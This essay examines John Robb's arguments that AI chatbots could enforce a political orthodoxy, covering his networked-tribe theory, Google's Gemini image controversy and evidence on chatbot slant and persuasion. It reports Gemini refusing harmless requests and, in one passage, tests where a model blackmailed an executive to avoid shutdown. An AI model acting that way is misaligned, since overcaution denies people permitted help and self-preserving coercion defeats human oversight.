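# John Robb on AI chatbots, alignment and the enforcement of orthodoxy

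## From online insurgencies to the Long Night, 2003 to 2022

John Robb is an American military analyst who writes Global Guerrillas, a newsletter on war, politics and technology. He argues that AI chatbots give whoever trains and filters them a way to press one set of beliefs on everyone else. Because he expects people to use these systems for schooling, work and advice, he treats the choice of values that go into them as a political prize, and he wants people to have AI they control themselves. He developed most of this argument before the chatbots appeared, between 2003 and 2022, from what he saw in Iraq, street protests, Donald Trump's first presidential campaign and the bans imposed by social media companies.

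Robb described how he came to the subject in an October 2020 interview for Voices of VR's *Networked Tribalism*. He studied astronautical engineering at the US Air Force Academy, flew counterterrorism missions for special operations units for five years, and then took an MBA at Yale. From 1995 to 1997 he covered the internet at Forrester Research, a technology research firm, and he thinks he was probably the first professional analyst to do so. Later he ran UserLand Software, a small company that helped to spread blogging and RSS, the format that lets readers subscribe to websites. He also got his method from Forrester. He told the interviewer that decision-makers freeze when things change too fast for old models, and that a rough framework can get them moving again if it is close enough. That standard is sensible for advising a worried executive, but loose for forecasting the future of free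 thought.

### Seventy groups and one goal

Robb started the Global Guerrillas blog in 2003 because he saw the war in Iraq differently from the official analysts. American planners expected one or two large insurgent organisations, each with a hierarchy they could dismantle from the bottom up. Robb saw about 70 groups, including several kinds of jihadi, nationalists for and against Saddam Hussein, and criminal gangs. Many were enemies of one another, yet they fought as if they had a common plan.

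His explanation, which he gave in 2019 on The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on Asymmetric & Networked Conflict & Strategy*, drew on open-source software. Strangers who build an open-source program together need only a "plausible promise", a goal simple enough for all of them to accept. In Iraq the goal was to throw the Americans out, and nobody had to give orders. When one group succeeded with a new bomb or a new target, the press covered it and other groups copied the method until it stopped working. Robb compared the coverage to the scent trail an ant leaves on its way back from food. By his figures, the United States ran a $3 billion programme against roadside bombs and released new countermeasures every three to six months, and the insurgents answered each one within two weeks.

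He took the idea to a general audience in a New York Times op-ed, *The Open-Source War* (Robb, 2005). His main practical warning, in a passage that Military.com reprinted in *"Open Source War" Hits the Times* (2005), was that an attempt to out-innovate such an enemy would most likely fail. His book *Brave New War* followed in 2007. Small Wars Journal's review, *Global Guerrillas* (2007), called it "a rather brilliant synthesis" of existing ideas about guerrilla and network warfare. Crooked Timber's *Money for old rope?* was less friendly, saying Robb came across as "a classic, Washington idea-salesman" who dressed up possibly sharp insights in technological hyperbole. The two judgements are compatible, since the picture of many small groups copying one another is useful even though the two-week figure rests on Robb's word.

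Robb next saw the pattern in protest movements, first in Colombia's mass protests against the FARC guerrillas, and then in Tunisia and Egypt, Occupy Wall Street and the Tea Party. His best case is Egypt, where the crowds agreed on little except that President Hosni Mubarak must go. The government therefore had no concession to offer that would satisfy enough of them, and the crowds ignored anyone who tried to move them on to constitutional reform. This looseness was also a weakness, because a movement of this kind has no reason to stay together once it wins. When Robb discussed this history in March 2025, on The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on How a Networked Organization Blitzed D.C*, his host objected that Egypt had merely exchanged Mubarak for a worse dictator and that Occupy had left behind little more than a slogan.

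Robb thinks the model entered American electoral politics in 2015 and 2016. Trump was the plausible promise, a means of disrupting the establishment that people with incompatible aims could all support. Robb argues that his supporters weren't judging him as a person, which is why the *Access Hollywood* recording, in which he boasted of groping women, did so little damage. New material came from places like The_Donald, a Reddit forum whose members voted on slogans and jokes until the best reached Fox News and Trump himself. Jim Rutt, who ran software over the forum at the time, confirms much of this but says most of the material began on other sites, such as 4chan, and The_Donald amplified it. After the election, Robb says, the insurgency dispersed and left Trump to govern alone.

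### Red, blue and the three realms of war

Trump's opponents had meanwhile formed a movement too. In 2019 Robb called the two sides the "insurgency" and the "resistance". He now calls them the red network and the blue network, and says they steer the Republican and Democratic parties. The blue network interested him more because it had found a way to stay together. It became what he calls a networked tribe, a large online group united by a shared identity and shared enemies, without any organisation.

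The enemies matter most. Robb told Voices of VR that two members of an anti-racist movement will disagree about what justice requires but can agree that an act is racist when they see it. Social media suits this kind of bond because users face too much information to read and weigh. They pick out the pieces that fit a pattern they already hold, and millions can maintain the same pattern together.

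Robb describes how the networks fight using the ideas of John Boyd, an American military strategist who divided war into moral, psychological and physical realms. He applied these realms to online conflict on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification. He placed Trump's habit of changing the subject every other day in the psychological realm, since it never gave opponents time to put together an answer. The blue network fights in the moral realm, using shame and the fear of exclusion to break up the other side and keep its own side in line. The physical realm is attrition, which means wearing down an enemy until he cannot continue, and Robb said bans do this online: "if you're banned and you're disconnected, that's attrition warfare."

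The analogy treats bans as acts of war, which assumes that the companies behind them had taken a side. That assumption needs evidence, because a company enforcing a rule against threats of violence also removes accounts, and the two can look the same from outside. Robb's answer is that the blue network won over the people who ran the platforms by persuading them that the red network was evil and a threat to everybody. His case therefore depends on why the companies imposed the bans.

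By October 2020 Robb was already calling the result he feared "alignment", meaning the alignment of people and institutions. His model was *Gleichschaltung*, the Nazi programme of 1933 and 1934 that brought companies, unions and even hobby clubs into line and removed those who disagreed. He worried that a networked tribe could do the same without a state or a secret police, since ordinary users would find the deviants and employers and platforms would exclude them. He thought the American left was closer to this than the right, and that China, which worked through its government, was closer still. He thought the right tended towards Russian-style chaos, which could turn out just as ugly.

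### The Long Night

Robb's name for the end of that road is the Long Night. He dates the idea to 2017, and Robb (2025), in *The Pursuit of Chaos*, defines it as "an all encompassing network orthodoxy" that technology companies, AIs and hundreds of millions of adherents enforce together. It narrows public thought to a single framework, prevents dissent and locks society into stagnation. (Later in 2025 he rewrote the definition around an AI-driven surveillance network.)

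Exopermaculture's *The Long Night Is Coming* (2019) preserves an early public mention of the long night, in a post that Robb sent out on 4 January 2019. Nearly all of the post is a letter from an anonymous friend. The friend predicted that the House would probably impeach Trump and the Senate would probably not convict him, which is what happened, and warned that neighbours were about to replace the federal government as the gravest threat to an American's liberty. The post has one line about Twitter and does not mention AI. Robb added only that he had spent a good part of the past year writing about the long night's arrival. The post therefore supports a date of 2018 or earlier for the name, while the 2017 date and the full definition come from his later account. Robb was already thinking about automated enforcement before the pandemic. In the 2019 interview with Rutt, he described pressure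 on the big technology companies to censor Trump's movement and to automate the censorship.

*John Robb on Hyper-networked Tribes, Digital Sovereignty, Digital Identity, Digital Rights*, an October 2021 interview on the security site OODA Loop, contains the fullest early version of the argument. Robb begins with a movement that regards disagreement as dangerous and presses the companies that own the channels of communication to suppress it. Those companies have AI that can follow the conversations of a billion people in real time and act on what it finds. Offenders suffer what Robb calls disconnection, the loss of their accounts and services. Because work and friendship depend on networks, they also lose their income and most of their social life. Other people see this and stop dissenting. With nobody pointing out its mistakes, the society keeps making them until it fails. As protection,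 Robb proposed a set of digital rights, including ownership of one's own data, and he made the case for them again in 2022.

The last step is an old argument for free inquiry. Robb told Hagens that if many separate communities try different ways of living with a technology, one may find an answer that the rest can copy, whereas a single system risks complete collapse. That seems right up to a point, but China, the nearest existing example he offers, kept advancing in science and industry under tight control of speech. Robb could reply that the failure comes later, but without some idea of how much later, this part of the forecast is very hard to test.

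### The bans of January 2021

In *The Long Night Returns*, Robb (2025) writes that the slide looked "inexorable" in 2020, as COVID arrived and Trump was disconnected. The pandemic had given governments and platforms a reason to suppress dissent about health, and Robb objected to the removal of anti-vaccine material. He also believes that censorship decided the 2020 election. In the 2025 interview with Rutt, he says Trump was everywhere on social media in 2016 and gone by 2020.

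This is overstated. Trump kept his Twitter and Facebook accounts throughout the campaign, though the companies put warning labels on some of his posts, and more than 70 million people voted for him. Robb was more careful in 2021, when he told OODA Loop that changes to Facebook's algorithms had probably reduced Trump's reach, but that nobody could measure the effect accurately because outsiders had no access to the data. He did not explain in the later interview why he had become more certain.

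*Parler and the Road to the Capitol Attack* (Rondeaux, 2023) recounts how the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and a surge of violent content online prompted Twitter and Facebook to ban Trump. Amazon, Google and Apple cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. Robb said in City Journal's *The Dark Side of the Global Village* that the episode proved that "networked corporations are now in control of our political system", and he predicted "a Long Night of automated repression".

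A handful of companies did silence a sitting president within days, without the involvement of any court or legislature, but the evidence that they did it to enforce an orthodoxy is much weaker. According to WNYC's *How Online Extremists Are Planning For Inauguration Day*, Donald Trump Jr. called the removal of Parler a purge of conservative ideas, while Google cited explicit threats to public safety. Parler had reportedly left up a post that proposed about twenty coordinated "hits". It sued and denied that it was friendly to extremists. Both motives may have played a part, but the companies acted after a riot and open threats, so the case is poor evidence of how they treat peaceful dissent.

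A smaller case from Rutt's own experience supports Robb's argument better. The day after Joe Biden's inauguration, Facebook deleted the accounts of Rutt and two others who ran a harmless discussion group about social reform. It gave no reason and allowed no appeal, but reversed the decision about twelve hours later, after the podcaster Joe Rogan and others protested loudly. Rutt can show that an automated system made a serious mistake and that well-known friends got it corrected. He also suspects that Facebook had tightened its algorithm for political reasons, but he cannot show this.

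In May 2021 Robb went further and said that the largest AI projects were aimed at real-time censorship. Platforms were using machine learning to screen posts on an enormous scale, but his description of the field was wrong, or at least far too narrow. One of the largest and best-known AI projects of the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 to produce text of any kind.

He also told City Journal to expect no political backlash against the companies, because the public had applauded, the companies could offer to let Trump back, and politicians were afraid of them. Florida and Texas passed laws against such bans that year, but federal judges blocked both. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and restored Trump's account within weeks. Robb treats Musk as a wildcard who interrupted a process that would otherwise have crushed all resistance. Rutt thinks opinion had already turned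 by the summer of 2021. Whoever is right, the sale of one company partly reversed a system that was supposed to lock itself in.

### How a chatbot is made

Up to this point, the AI in Robb's argument reads what people write and decides whether it can stay up. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced the public to AI that wrote the answers itself. People's choices shape such a system at several stages.

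A developer first trains a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of books, websites and other writing. The network picks up grammar, facts, styles of argument and many prejudices. Someone has to decide what to include in the collection, but it is too large for anyone to read in full.

The raw model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common online. To tune it, the developer has people write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Raters then compare several answers to the same request and choose the best. The developer typically uses those choices to train a second model, which predicts what a rater would prefer, and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Some developers have another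 AI do part of the rating by judging answers against written principles. Whoever writes the principles, or the raters' guidelines, strongly influences what the chatbot will discuss, what it refuses, and which views it presents as reasonable.

The company has two further controls while the chatbot is in use. It can place hidden instructions before every conversation, telling the chatbot how to behave or which subjects to treat with care, and it can change them in minutes without retraining. It can also run separate filters that check the user's request or the draft answer and block or replace whatever breaks the rules. This filtering is the familiar kind of moderation, and a user may at least notice it when a reply disappears.

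Tuning a chatbot is harder to notice than deleting a post from a social network. Someone whose post is deleted knows that it existed, but a tuned chatbot may never produce a certain argument, and the user has nothing to compare its answer with. But tuning is imprecise, because it makes some answers more likely and others less likely across an endless variety of requests. A chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous questions often refuses harmless ones that resemble them, and determined users find wordings that get past the rules. Developers regularly discover behaviour in their own chatbots that they didn't intend.

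## Alignment as a fight over values, and the Gemini images, 2023 to 2024

Robb brought chatbots into his argument most clearly in a conversation with Nate Hagens, recorded on 4 December 2023 and released on 21 February 2024 (The Great Simplification, *Networked Tribalism, AI, and Asteroids*, 2024). By coincidence, people began posting pictures of Black and Asian Founding Fathers made with Google's chatbot, Gemini, on the day the episode was released. Robb had made his case eleven weeks before the controversy that seemed to illustrate it.

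### The argument, step by step

Robb made his points in passing, between questions about oil and asteroids. In order, they come to this:

1. AI will become the interface to almost everything. It will be in every product and service, or running behind it.
2. Whoever trains an AI builds values into it.
3. "Alignment" is the name for the contest over whose values those will be.
4. AI will persuade people as well as scold them, and it can work on a billion people at once.
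5. Whoever wins the contest will therefore shape what most people believe.

The most secure claim is that training builds in values. Robb told The Great Simplification that a model trained only to predict text contains a "raw conceptual model of our civilization's abstract space", which the companies keep to themselves. Tuning then confines its answers within limits, which he described as "kind of driving it insane". His account understates the raw model's prejudices, which come from the web. Leaving them alone is also a choice of values.

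On persuasion, Robb relied on memory. He recalled Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that an AI with greater than human intelligence would show it above all in its power to persuade. Altman had written that October that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Altman's actual statement supports Robb's argument better, since the danger would come sooner, but it was a forecast by someone whose company sells AI. Experiments on persuasion are better evidence, and they belong in the discussion of Robb's later forecasts.

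The conclusion also depends on people using only a few AIs, because nobody wins the contest if they use many with different values. Robb expects one or two American companies to "destroy everybody", with a couple of Chinese ones alongside. He bases this on Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its users, so that one network is worth twice as much as two networks of half its size. The rule fits chatbots less well than telephones and social media, which people join because other people are there, since someone who wants help with a letter gains little from a chatbot's other users. The cost of training the best models does favour a few rich companies, but that is a different argument and makes monopoly less certain.

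By early 2024, a small company could put its own values into a chatbot. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* mentions that Gab, a right-wing social network, had launched 91 chatbots in about a month, with explicit instructions to deny the Holocaust and call climate change a scam. Robb is right that there is a contest over values, but it is much less clear whether anyone can win it outright.

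He also gave Hagens two conflicting accounts of what drives the companies. In one, they have to satisfy the mass market, because nobody will pay to train an AI that people dislike and won't use. In the other, they impose alignment even when it loses them money: "You must comply. It doesn't really matter if you don't make more money." He cited Disney, which he said had lost more than half its value that way. Disney's shares did fall that far between early 2021 and late 2023, but the company was also losing billions of dollars on streaming while its cable television business shrank.

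### The child's tutor

Robb's main example is the AI tutor, which he thinks parents will give their children because it will be better than any teacher in what he calls an industrial school. In his 2023 essay *Technological Resilience*, he had already described a Harvard freshman who asked her instructors to grade work written by ChatGPT. The grades ran from A to B-minus and averaged 3.57. He concluded that AI was close to approximating the body of knowledge that universities teach.

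Hagens asked whether he could tell the tutor to leave out opinions and teach his children only what science can demonstrate. Robb didn't think that would be possible. He gave no reason, but one could be that a tutor has to choose what to emphasize even if everything it says is true. If a twelve-year-old asks why the Soviet Union collapsed, the tutor could mention central planning, the price of oil, nationalism in the republics and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions. All of these mattered, but the tutor has to put one first and decide how long to spend on each. If the child then says that communism was a good idea that people carried out badly, the tutor can praise the remark, challenge it or move on. A child who spends thousands of hours with the tutor will learn from those choices what is important and what is respectable to think.

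Long division leaves far less room for this. Robb's unqualified answer is too strong for much of what schools teach, but about right for history, literature and civics.

Teachers and textbook committees already make the same choices, but one company could make them for millions of children. The conversations would be private and vary from child to child, so parents couldn't check them by reading a textbook. A text-based tutor does leave a full transcript, though, unlike a classroom teacher. Parents and researchers could search those transcripts for a slant if the company let them.

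Robb concluded that parents would have no choice in how their children are raised if a single group got to align everything. That follows only if families cannot switch to another tutor. His proposed solution was open-source AI, which he had already argued for in March 2023 in *AI at the Crossroads*, where he called closed AIs dangerous (Robb, 2023). He returned to the tutor in a December 2025 post, writing that it would guide children's "character development towards an orthodox alignment".

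### Two meanings of alignment

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making a system reliably pursue its intended goals. Project Liberty, which campaigns for people's control over their data, divides the problem in two in a newsletter. Outer alignment means setting the right objective, and inner alignment concerns whether the system has adopted it, which may not be clear from its answers alone.

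Robb is concerned with who sets the objective, which is one part of outer alignment. It's a fair question, and technical success won't answer it, because even a perfectly obedient AI has to obey somebody. Someone must decide whether a chatbot asked about abortion should argue one side, give both or decline to answer, which is also a policy. Critics of the field have complained for years that researchers dismiss the question of who decides.

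Robb's account leaves out AI systems that deceive or disobey the people who trained them. An October 2025 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025) discussed the worry that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so training may produce "alien drives" nobody intended. Project Liberty cites a finding by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that some models resorted to deception and blackmail in tests. In one simulated company, a model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him, which neither the red network nor the blue network had asked it to do.

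Robb's forecast assumes that whoever wins the contest will get a machine that does what the winner wants. If training is unreliable, the blue network could capture every AI company in America and still not get the tutor it wanted. The Long Night would then be harder to build, but parents would still have reason to worry about a tutor teaching something nobody chose.

In *Locking Down Autonomy*, a post of 30 June 2026, Robb called AI chief executives' claims that autonomous AI is dangerous "self-serving", and said they were prompting the government to limit competition, particularly from open-source models. He may be right about the motive, but a company can profit from a true warning, and the motive doesn't explain away the test results.

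Another problem is that Robb uses "alignment" in two senses. In 2020 he meant bringing people and institutions into line, and with Hagens he meant putting values into machines. The phrase "You must comply" shifts from one meaning to the other. Training a chatbot to take a certain view doesn't make its users adopt it unless the chatbot persuades them, and Robb's only evidence on persuasion in the interview was the half-remembered remark by Altman.

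### The Gemini pictures

Google gave Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, the ability to make pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Controversy began on Wednesday 21 February, when, as Morris (2024) reported in Fortune, social media users started pointing out that Gemini was drawing the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* lists other requests with similar results, including Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* describes images of a Black man who appeared to represent George Washington, and of Black and Asian men and women as Nazi-era soldiers. A former Google employee asked for groups of Australian, British and American people and got no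 white people.

Google admitted on X that same Wednesday that Gemini was "missing the mark". On Thursday it paused Gemini's generation of all pictures of people. On Friday it published an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, as Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, described two faults. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce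 exactly that, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group.

He did not describe the mechanism, but Platformer reported that Gemini was rewriting users' requests before it made the pictures. A hidden instruction told the chatbot to vary the ethnicity and sex of any people in the picture. Google did not publish the instruction, so the wording in this example is only illustrative. If a user typed "German soldiers in 1943", the chatbot would write a description such as "a Black man, an Asian woman and a white man in German army uniform, 1943" and pass it to a separate image generator, a Google model called Imagen 2. The generator would draw what was described, so the picture would be false even though both programs had worked as designed.

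The same instruction gives several believable pictures when the request is for someone walking a dog, so a tester who tried only everyday scenes would have seen nothing wrong. To avoid the error, the chatbot must also detect when a request concerns people whose appearance is historically documented. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it in time.

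### Why Google built it that way

Many commentators blamed the politics of Google's staff. The lawyer Baker (2024), in *Google’s Gemini Tells Us Exactly What’s Wrong with Silicon Valley*, argued that the results were "entirely deliberate". Others cited old tweets by Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, as evidence of its makers' views. From the New World's *Google Gemini’s Woke Catechism* examined Google's technical paper on Gemini and concluded that the company had trained the model to follow far-left ideology and that the technical paper connected this work to President Biden's executive order on AI. The order did address discrimination by algorithms, but it did not require racial diversity in images of historical groups such as Vikings.

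Spiked's *The tech overlords want to reshape reality* (2024) is the closest of these readings to Robb's. It calls the implications "totalitarian" and quotes the commentator Andrew Sullivan, who feared that Google could create a false reality and load it into "every schoolchild’s research project", a scenario similar to Robb's tutor.

Baker is right that Google chose to diversify its pictures, as Raghavan acknowledged. The dispute is over whether anyone chose the false history. The pictures of Black Nazi soldiers are poor evidence that they did, because an activist promoting diversity would have had no reason to want them. The refusals are better evidence of a political slant. If Gemini treated requests for white people as sensitive but drew other groups, someone's idea of which requests are risky probably influenced the training or the rules, even if nobody meant to ban white faces.

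A more mundane explanation is that Google was trying to correct for bias in its data. Image generators learn from pictures posted online and default to whatever is most common there. John Herrman of New York magazine, quoted in Platformer, recalled that an early version of Midjourney, a rival generator, produced much the same pouting white woman each time it was given the word "woman". Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, mocked Gemini's pictures but also took them for an overdone attempt to guard against such bias. OpenAI had done something similar the year before, when ChatGPT added gender and racial diversity to requests for its image generator, DALL-E 3. This precedent makes a plot inside Google less likely, but it also gives Robb some support, because two competing companies had separately decided to edit users' requests in the same direction.

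Fear of bad publicity explains much of the rest. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business, that the most charitable explanation for Google's conduct was "abject timidity". The Ruffian's *The Google Gemini Debacle Shows Us Why Office Politics Matters* blamed an internal culture that had lost touch with the typical user, and concluded: "The real alignment problem is the human one." That sentence fits Robb's view, but the article recommended better management and predicted a market of AI brands with different worldviews, like newspapers.

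These explanations are compatible. Skewed data gave Google a reason to intervene, fear of embarrassment made it intervene heavily, and a workforce with broadly similar politics may not have noticed how the result would look to everyone else. None of this requires a movement giving orders, and neither does Robb's theory, in which a networked tribe works through shared assumptions. His explanation is therefore hard to tell from ordinary groupthink in one large company.

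### Withdrawn within two days

No post by Robb about the Gemini pictures has come to light, so his view of them has to be inferred. His framework implies that the model contained the blue network's values and overrode users' instructions without telling them. The pictures also fit his 2025 description of the orthodoxy as "unmoored by history, culture and experience". He would probably give Elon Musk some credit for the outcome, since the complaints spread on X (formerly Twitter) and Musk was among the loudest critics.

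X clearly mattered, but the story spread beyond it. The New York Post put it on the front page, and House Republicans took it up. Within days, the New York Times columnist Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, compared Gemini to an imaginary 1956 science fiction story about a computer that guides people to the answer to any question. According to Infonomena's *Google's Woke A.I. Fiasco Exposes Deeper Infowarp*, Google's share price fell and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the episode "completely unacceptable". Google did not bring back pictures of people until late August, and at first only for paying subscribers.

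Google dropped the feature about a day after complaints surged, whereas a company enforcing an orthodoxy regardless of the reaction would have kept it running. Robb gave Hagens one account in which companies answer to the mass market and another in which they must comply, and the first predicted Google's decision much better. The Gemini pictures are therefore a weak example of enforcement, and they show fairly strong limits on what a company can impose when the public can see the result and rivals offer the same service.

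But few slants are as easy to see as this one, because most people know what George Washington looked like. Slants in written answers are harder to see, and complaints about those continued after the pictures were gone. Stratechery noted that Gemini still wouldn't help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or help sell a goldfish. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a commentary from the following days, recorded that Google had fixed some of the problems with text but not others. Users could catch even those problems, because a refusal is obvious. To find an argument that a chatbot leaves out, someone has to put the same questions to many chatbots many times and compare the answers.

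## The forecast of AI-enforced conformity, 2025 and 2026

Robb's fullest forecast is "The Long Night Returns", published on 17 December 2025. He predicts who will build a system of enforced conformity in the United States, roughly when, and in what order.

Robb had changed the Long Night by then. In the version he dates to 2017, hundreds of millions of believers helped to enforce the orthodoxy. In the new one, a dominant political establishment promotes the orthodoxy and "a pervasive AI-fueled surveillance network" enforces it. Belief still matters, but machines now do most of the monitoring. This makes the forecast easier to fulfil, since a government can buy surveillance without first converting half the country. It also weakens the link to the blue network, because any government could buy the same surveillance.

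### Why 2029

Robb thinks Musk's purchase of Twitter only delayed the Long Night, because the protection lasts only while Musk controls it. He calls X the red network's "center of gravity" and credits Trump's supporters there with the 2024 victory. If Musk sells X or steps back, Robb expects the blue network to quickly bring the next owner into line.

Robb expected the red network to split, do badly in the 2026 midterm elections, and lose again in 2028 without Trump to hold it together. If the defeat was big enough to look like a mandate, he thought the Democrats would make control of the information system their first priority in 2029. Regulators would then delay Tesla's robots and self-driving cars, SpaceX's orbital data centres and the AI work at X. Musk funds growth through his companies' very high valuations, which depend on what investors expect the companies to do later, so delay alone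 would hurt him. Robb predicted that Musk would at least step away from X, while still using its data to build his chatbot, Grok. In April 2025 Robb had suggested that the blue network could also recover if ChatGPT launched a social network.

Threatening an owner's other businesses is a realistic way to influence a media company. But for Robb's forecast to come true, Democrats must win big, they must choose to use that power against X, Musk must back down, his successor must comply, and AI companies must comply too. Robb gives no odds, but if each step had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Musk had also merged X with the company that makes Grok in March 2025, so he couldn't easily give up one and keep the other.

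### A surveillance state as a service

Robb calls the system a "surveillance-state-as-a-service", a term modelled on "software as a service", which companies rent over the internet. It would start with censorship, using AI to analyse every conversation and image on every platform, and soon afterwards would do this in real time for a whole population.

Next, developers would align the AIs themselves by training them on orthodox views. The AIs would discourage, disparage or block conversations about unauthorised subjects. Robb says this would immediately affect the roughly one billion people who use AIs as friends, coworkers, therapists, advisers and tutors.

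Finally, every person would get an AI minder. It would build a detailed profile of the person, predict their behaviour, score them for threat and for deviation from authorised norms, and punish infractions. Punishments might be a rating of "unsuitable" for employment, reduced access to public services or police action.

Robb compares this with the Stasi, the East German secret police. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants for 16 million people, but it couldn't listen to most conversations. AI makes listening cheap. If each of 340 million Americans says 16,000 words a day, and a small model can process 750,000 words for ten cents, analysing everything they say would cost about $700,000 a day, or a quarter of a billion dollars a year. Recording it all would be much harder, although people already type a good part of it into their phones.

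Robb told the podcast Trust Revolution that companies had built all the components through normal product development, and that the system needs only "the political will or the political mistake to turn it on". His claim is nearly true of reading and profiling, but punishment would also require employers, police forces and benefits offices to act on the scores, and courts to let them.

Minders would also make mistakes, and one that wrongly flagged 1% of Americans would accuse 3.4 million people. Such errors may not trouble a government that mainly wants people to be careful. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) argues that such chilling effects are the real aim of many surveillance systems, and quotes Larry Ellison of Oracle: "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting." People who can't tell what a minder will flag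 may censor themselves more than the rules require.

### The European evidence

Robb says the Long Night is already advancing in the European Union, in a "crudely bureaucratic" form, to eliminate opposition to policies that have brought stagnation. He exaggerates the stagnation by saying that the EU's share of the world economy fell from about 30% in 2000 to 16% in 2025. Its present members' share in 2000 was roughly 22%, according to World Bank data.

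His main evidence is the fine of €120 million (about $140 million) that the EU imposed on X in December 2025. He says the fine was meant to make X open its data, so that the EU could prove breaches of its speech rules and fine the company again. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches. X sold "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking who was buying them. Its advertising archive left out what an advertisement was about and who had paid for it. X also obstructed researchers who wanted its public data. The Commission did not fine X for failing to remove posts.

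So Robb is right about the data but leaves out the rest. His suspicion about the next fine has some basis, since the Commission is still investigating how X handles illegal content and information manipulation, and researchers' findings could help that investigation. But access to the data would also help people who suspect censorship, as Robb did in 2021 when he complained that outsiders couldn't see Facebook's data.

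He also says the EU threatened Musk's other companies. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) similarly complains that the Commission based the fine on the turnover of everything Musk controls and drew in unrelated American companies. X, Musk and xAI Holdings had each appealed in February, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reported that the Commission would defend its decision in court.

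Robb claims that the EU is using access to its market to drive AI alignment, and the Commission did open an inquiry into Grok in January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the inquiry concerns illegal content such as manipulated sexual images, possibly including images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more and asks whether Europe can enforce its existing rules. If the regulator struggles to stop such images, it is far from being able to dictate what a chatbot teaches about history.

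### Thirty arrests a day

Robb's other evidence is that British police arrest 30 people a day under laws against "offensive speech". Britain left the EU in 2020, so these arrests can't illustrate an EU plan, but the number is sound. Attenborough's *Police make 30 arrests a day for offensive online messages* (2025) reports that The Times obtained records from 37 forces showing 12,183 arrests in 2023. Big Brother Watch's *Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026) counts at least 62,199 over five years, or 34 a day.

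Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, found that those arrests led police to charge 18,520 people and courts to convict 12,292, about one conviction for every five arrests. Sussex Police arrested nearly 11 people for every one they charged. An arrest can frighten someone into silence even without a conviction, so these figures support Robb's concern about punishment. But they don't show that police are enforcing a single orthodoxy, because neighbouring forces apply the same law so differently that some arrest 14 times as many people per head as others.

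The laws, which date from 1988 and 2003, also cover more than offensive opinions. Police use them against menacing and obscene messages, including some sent by post. Nobody can say how many of the arrests concerned politics. Hansard's *Online Communication Offence Arrests* (2025) records a Home Office minister's admission that the government doesn't collect arrest figures for these offences, although police replies to information requests suggested that arrests had roughly doubled in about seven years. The rise may not have continued, since the Free Speech Union cites a Daily Mail count, based on replies from 39 forces, that fell from 13,800 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024.

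Britain's Online Safety Act is closer to what Robb fears, because it makes companies do the filtering. Big Brother Watch found that Reddit had put age checks on news about the war in Gaza, a discussion of 1970s punk bands and a complaint about a paper cut. Nadine Dorries, the minister who took the law through the House of Commons, now says that a company's safest choice is often "to censor first and ask questions later". Parliament wanted to protect children, and adults can still read the posts if they prove their age. But the threat of a fine was enough to make companies use automated systems that filter too much, even though no tribe demanded it.

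By June 2026 Robb was calling Britain a "networked tyranny", and he had also changed his explanation. He now argued that a state that abandons nationalism loses its legitimacy and turns to coercion to keep control. The red and blue networks play little part in this account.

### Slant and persuasion

Much of the forecast depends on whether tuning can change what people believe. American chatbots seem to lean left. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), 10,007 Americans judged the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, followed by those of Musk's xAI. Since the slant appears even in Musk's models, it probably comes more from the training text and the raters than from anyone's plan. Telling the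 models to be neutral reduced it. However, the study measured how answers looked to readers, and an accurate answer can look partisan. Developers have since replaced those models.

A chatbot's political slant can influence people who don't know about it. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave about 300 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them which. The participants discussed obscure policies with it and divided up a city budget. Those with a slanted chatbot moved towards its position, even when that position went against their own party.

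*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest test of deliberate persuasion. The test measured the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain before and after they discussed political issues with AI models, covering 707 issues and 19 models in total. Tuning a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%. The most persuasive combination moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and some of the effect lasted at least a month.

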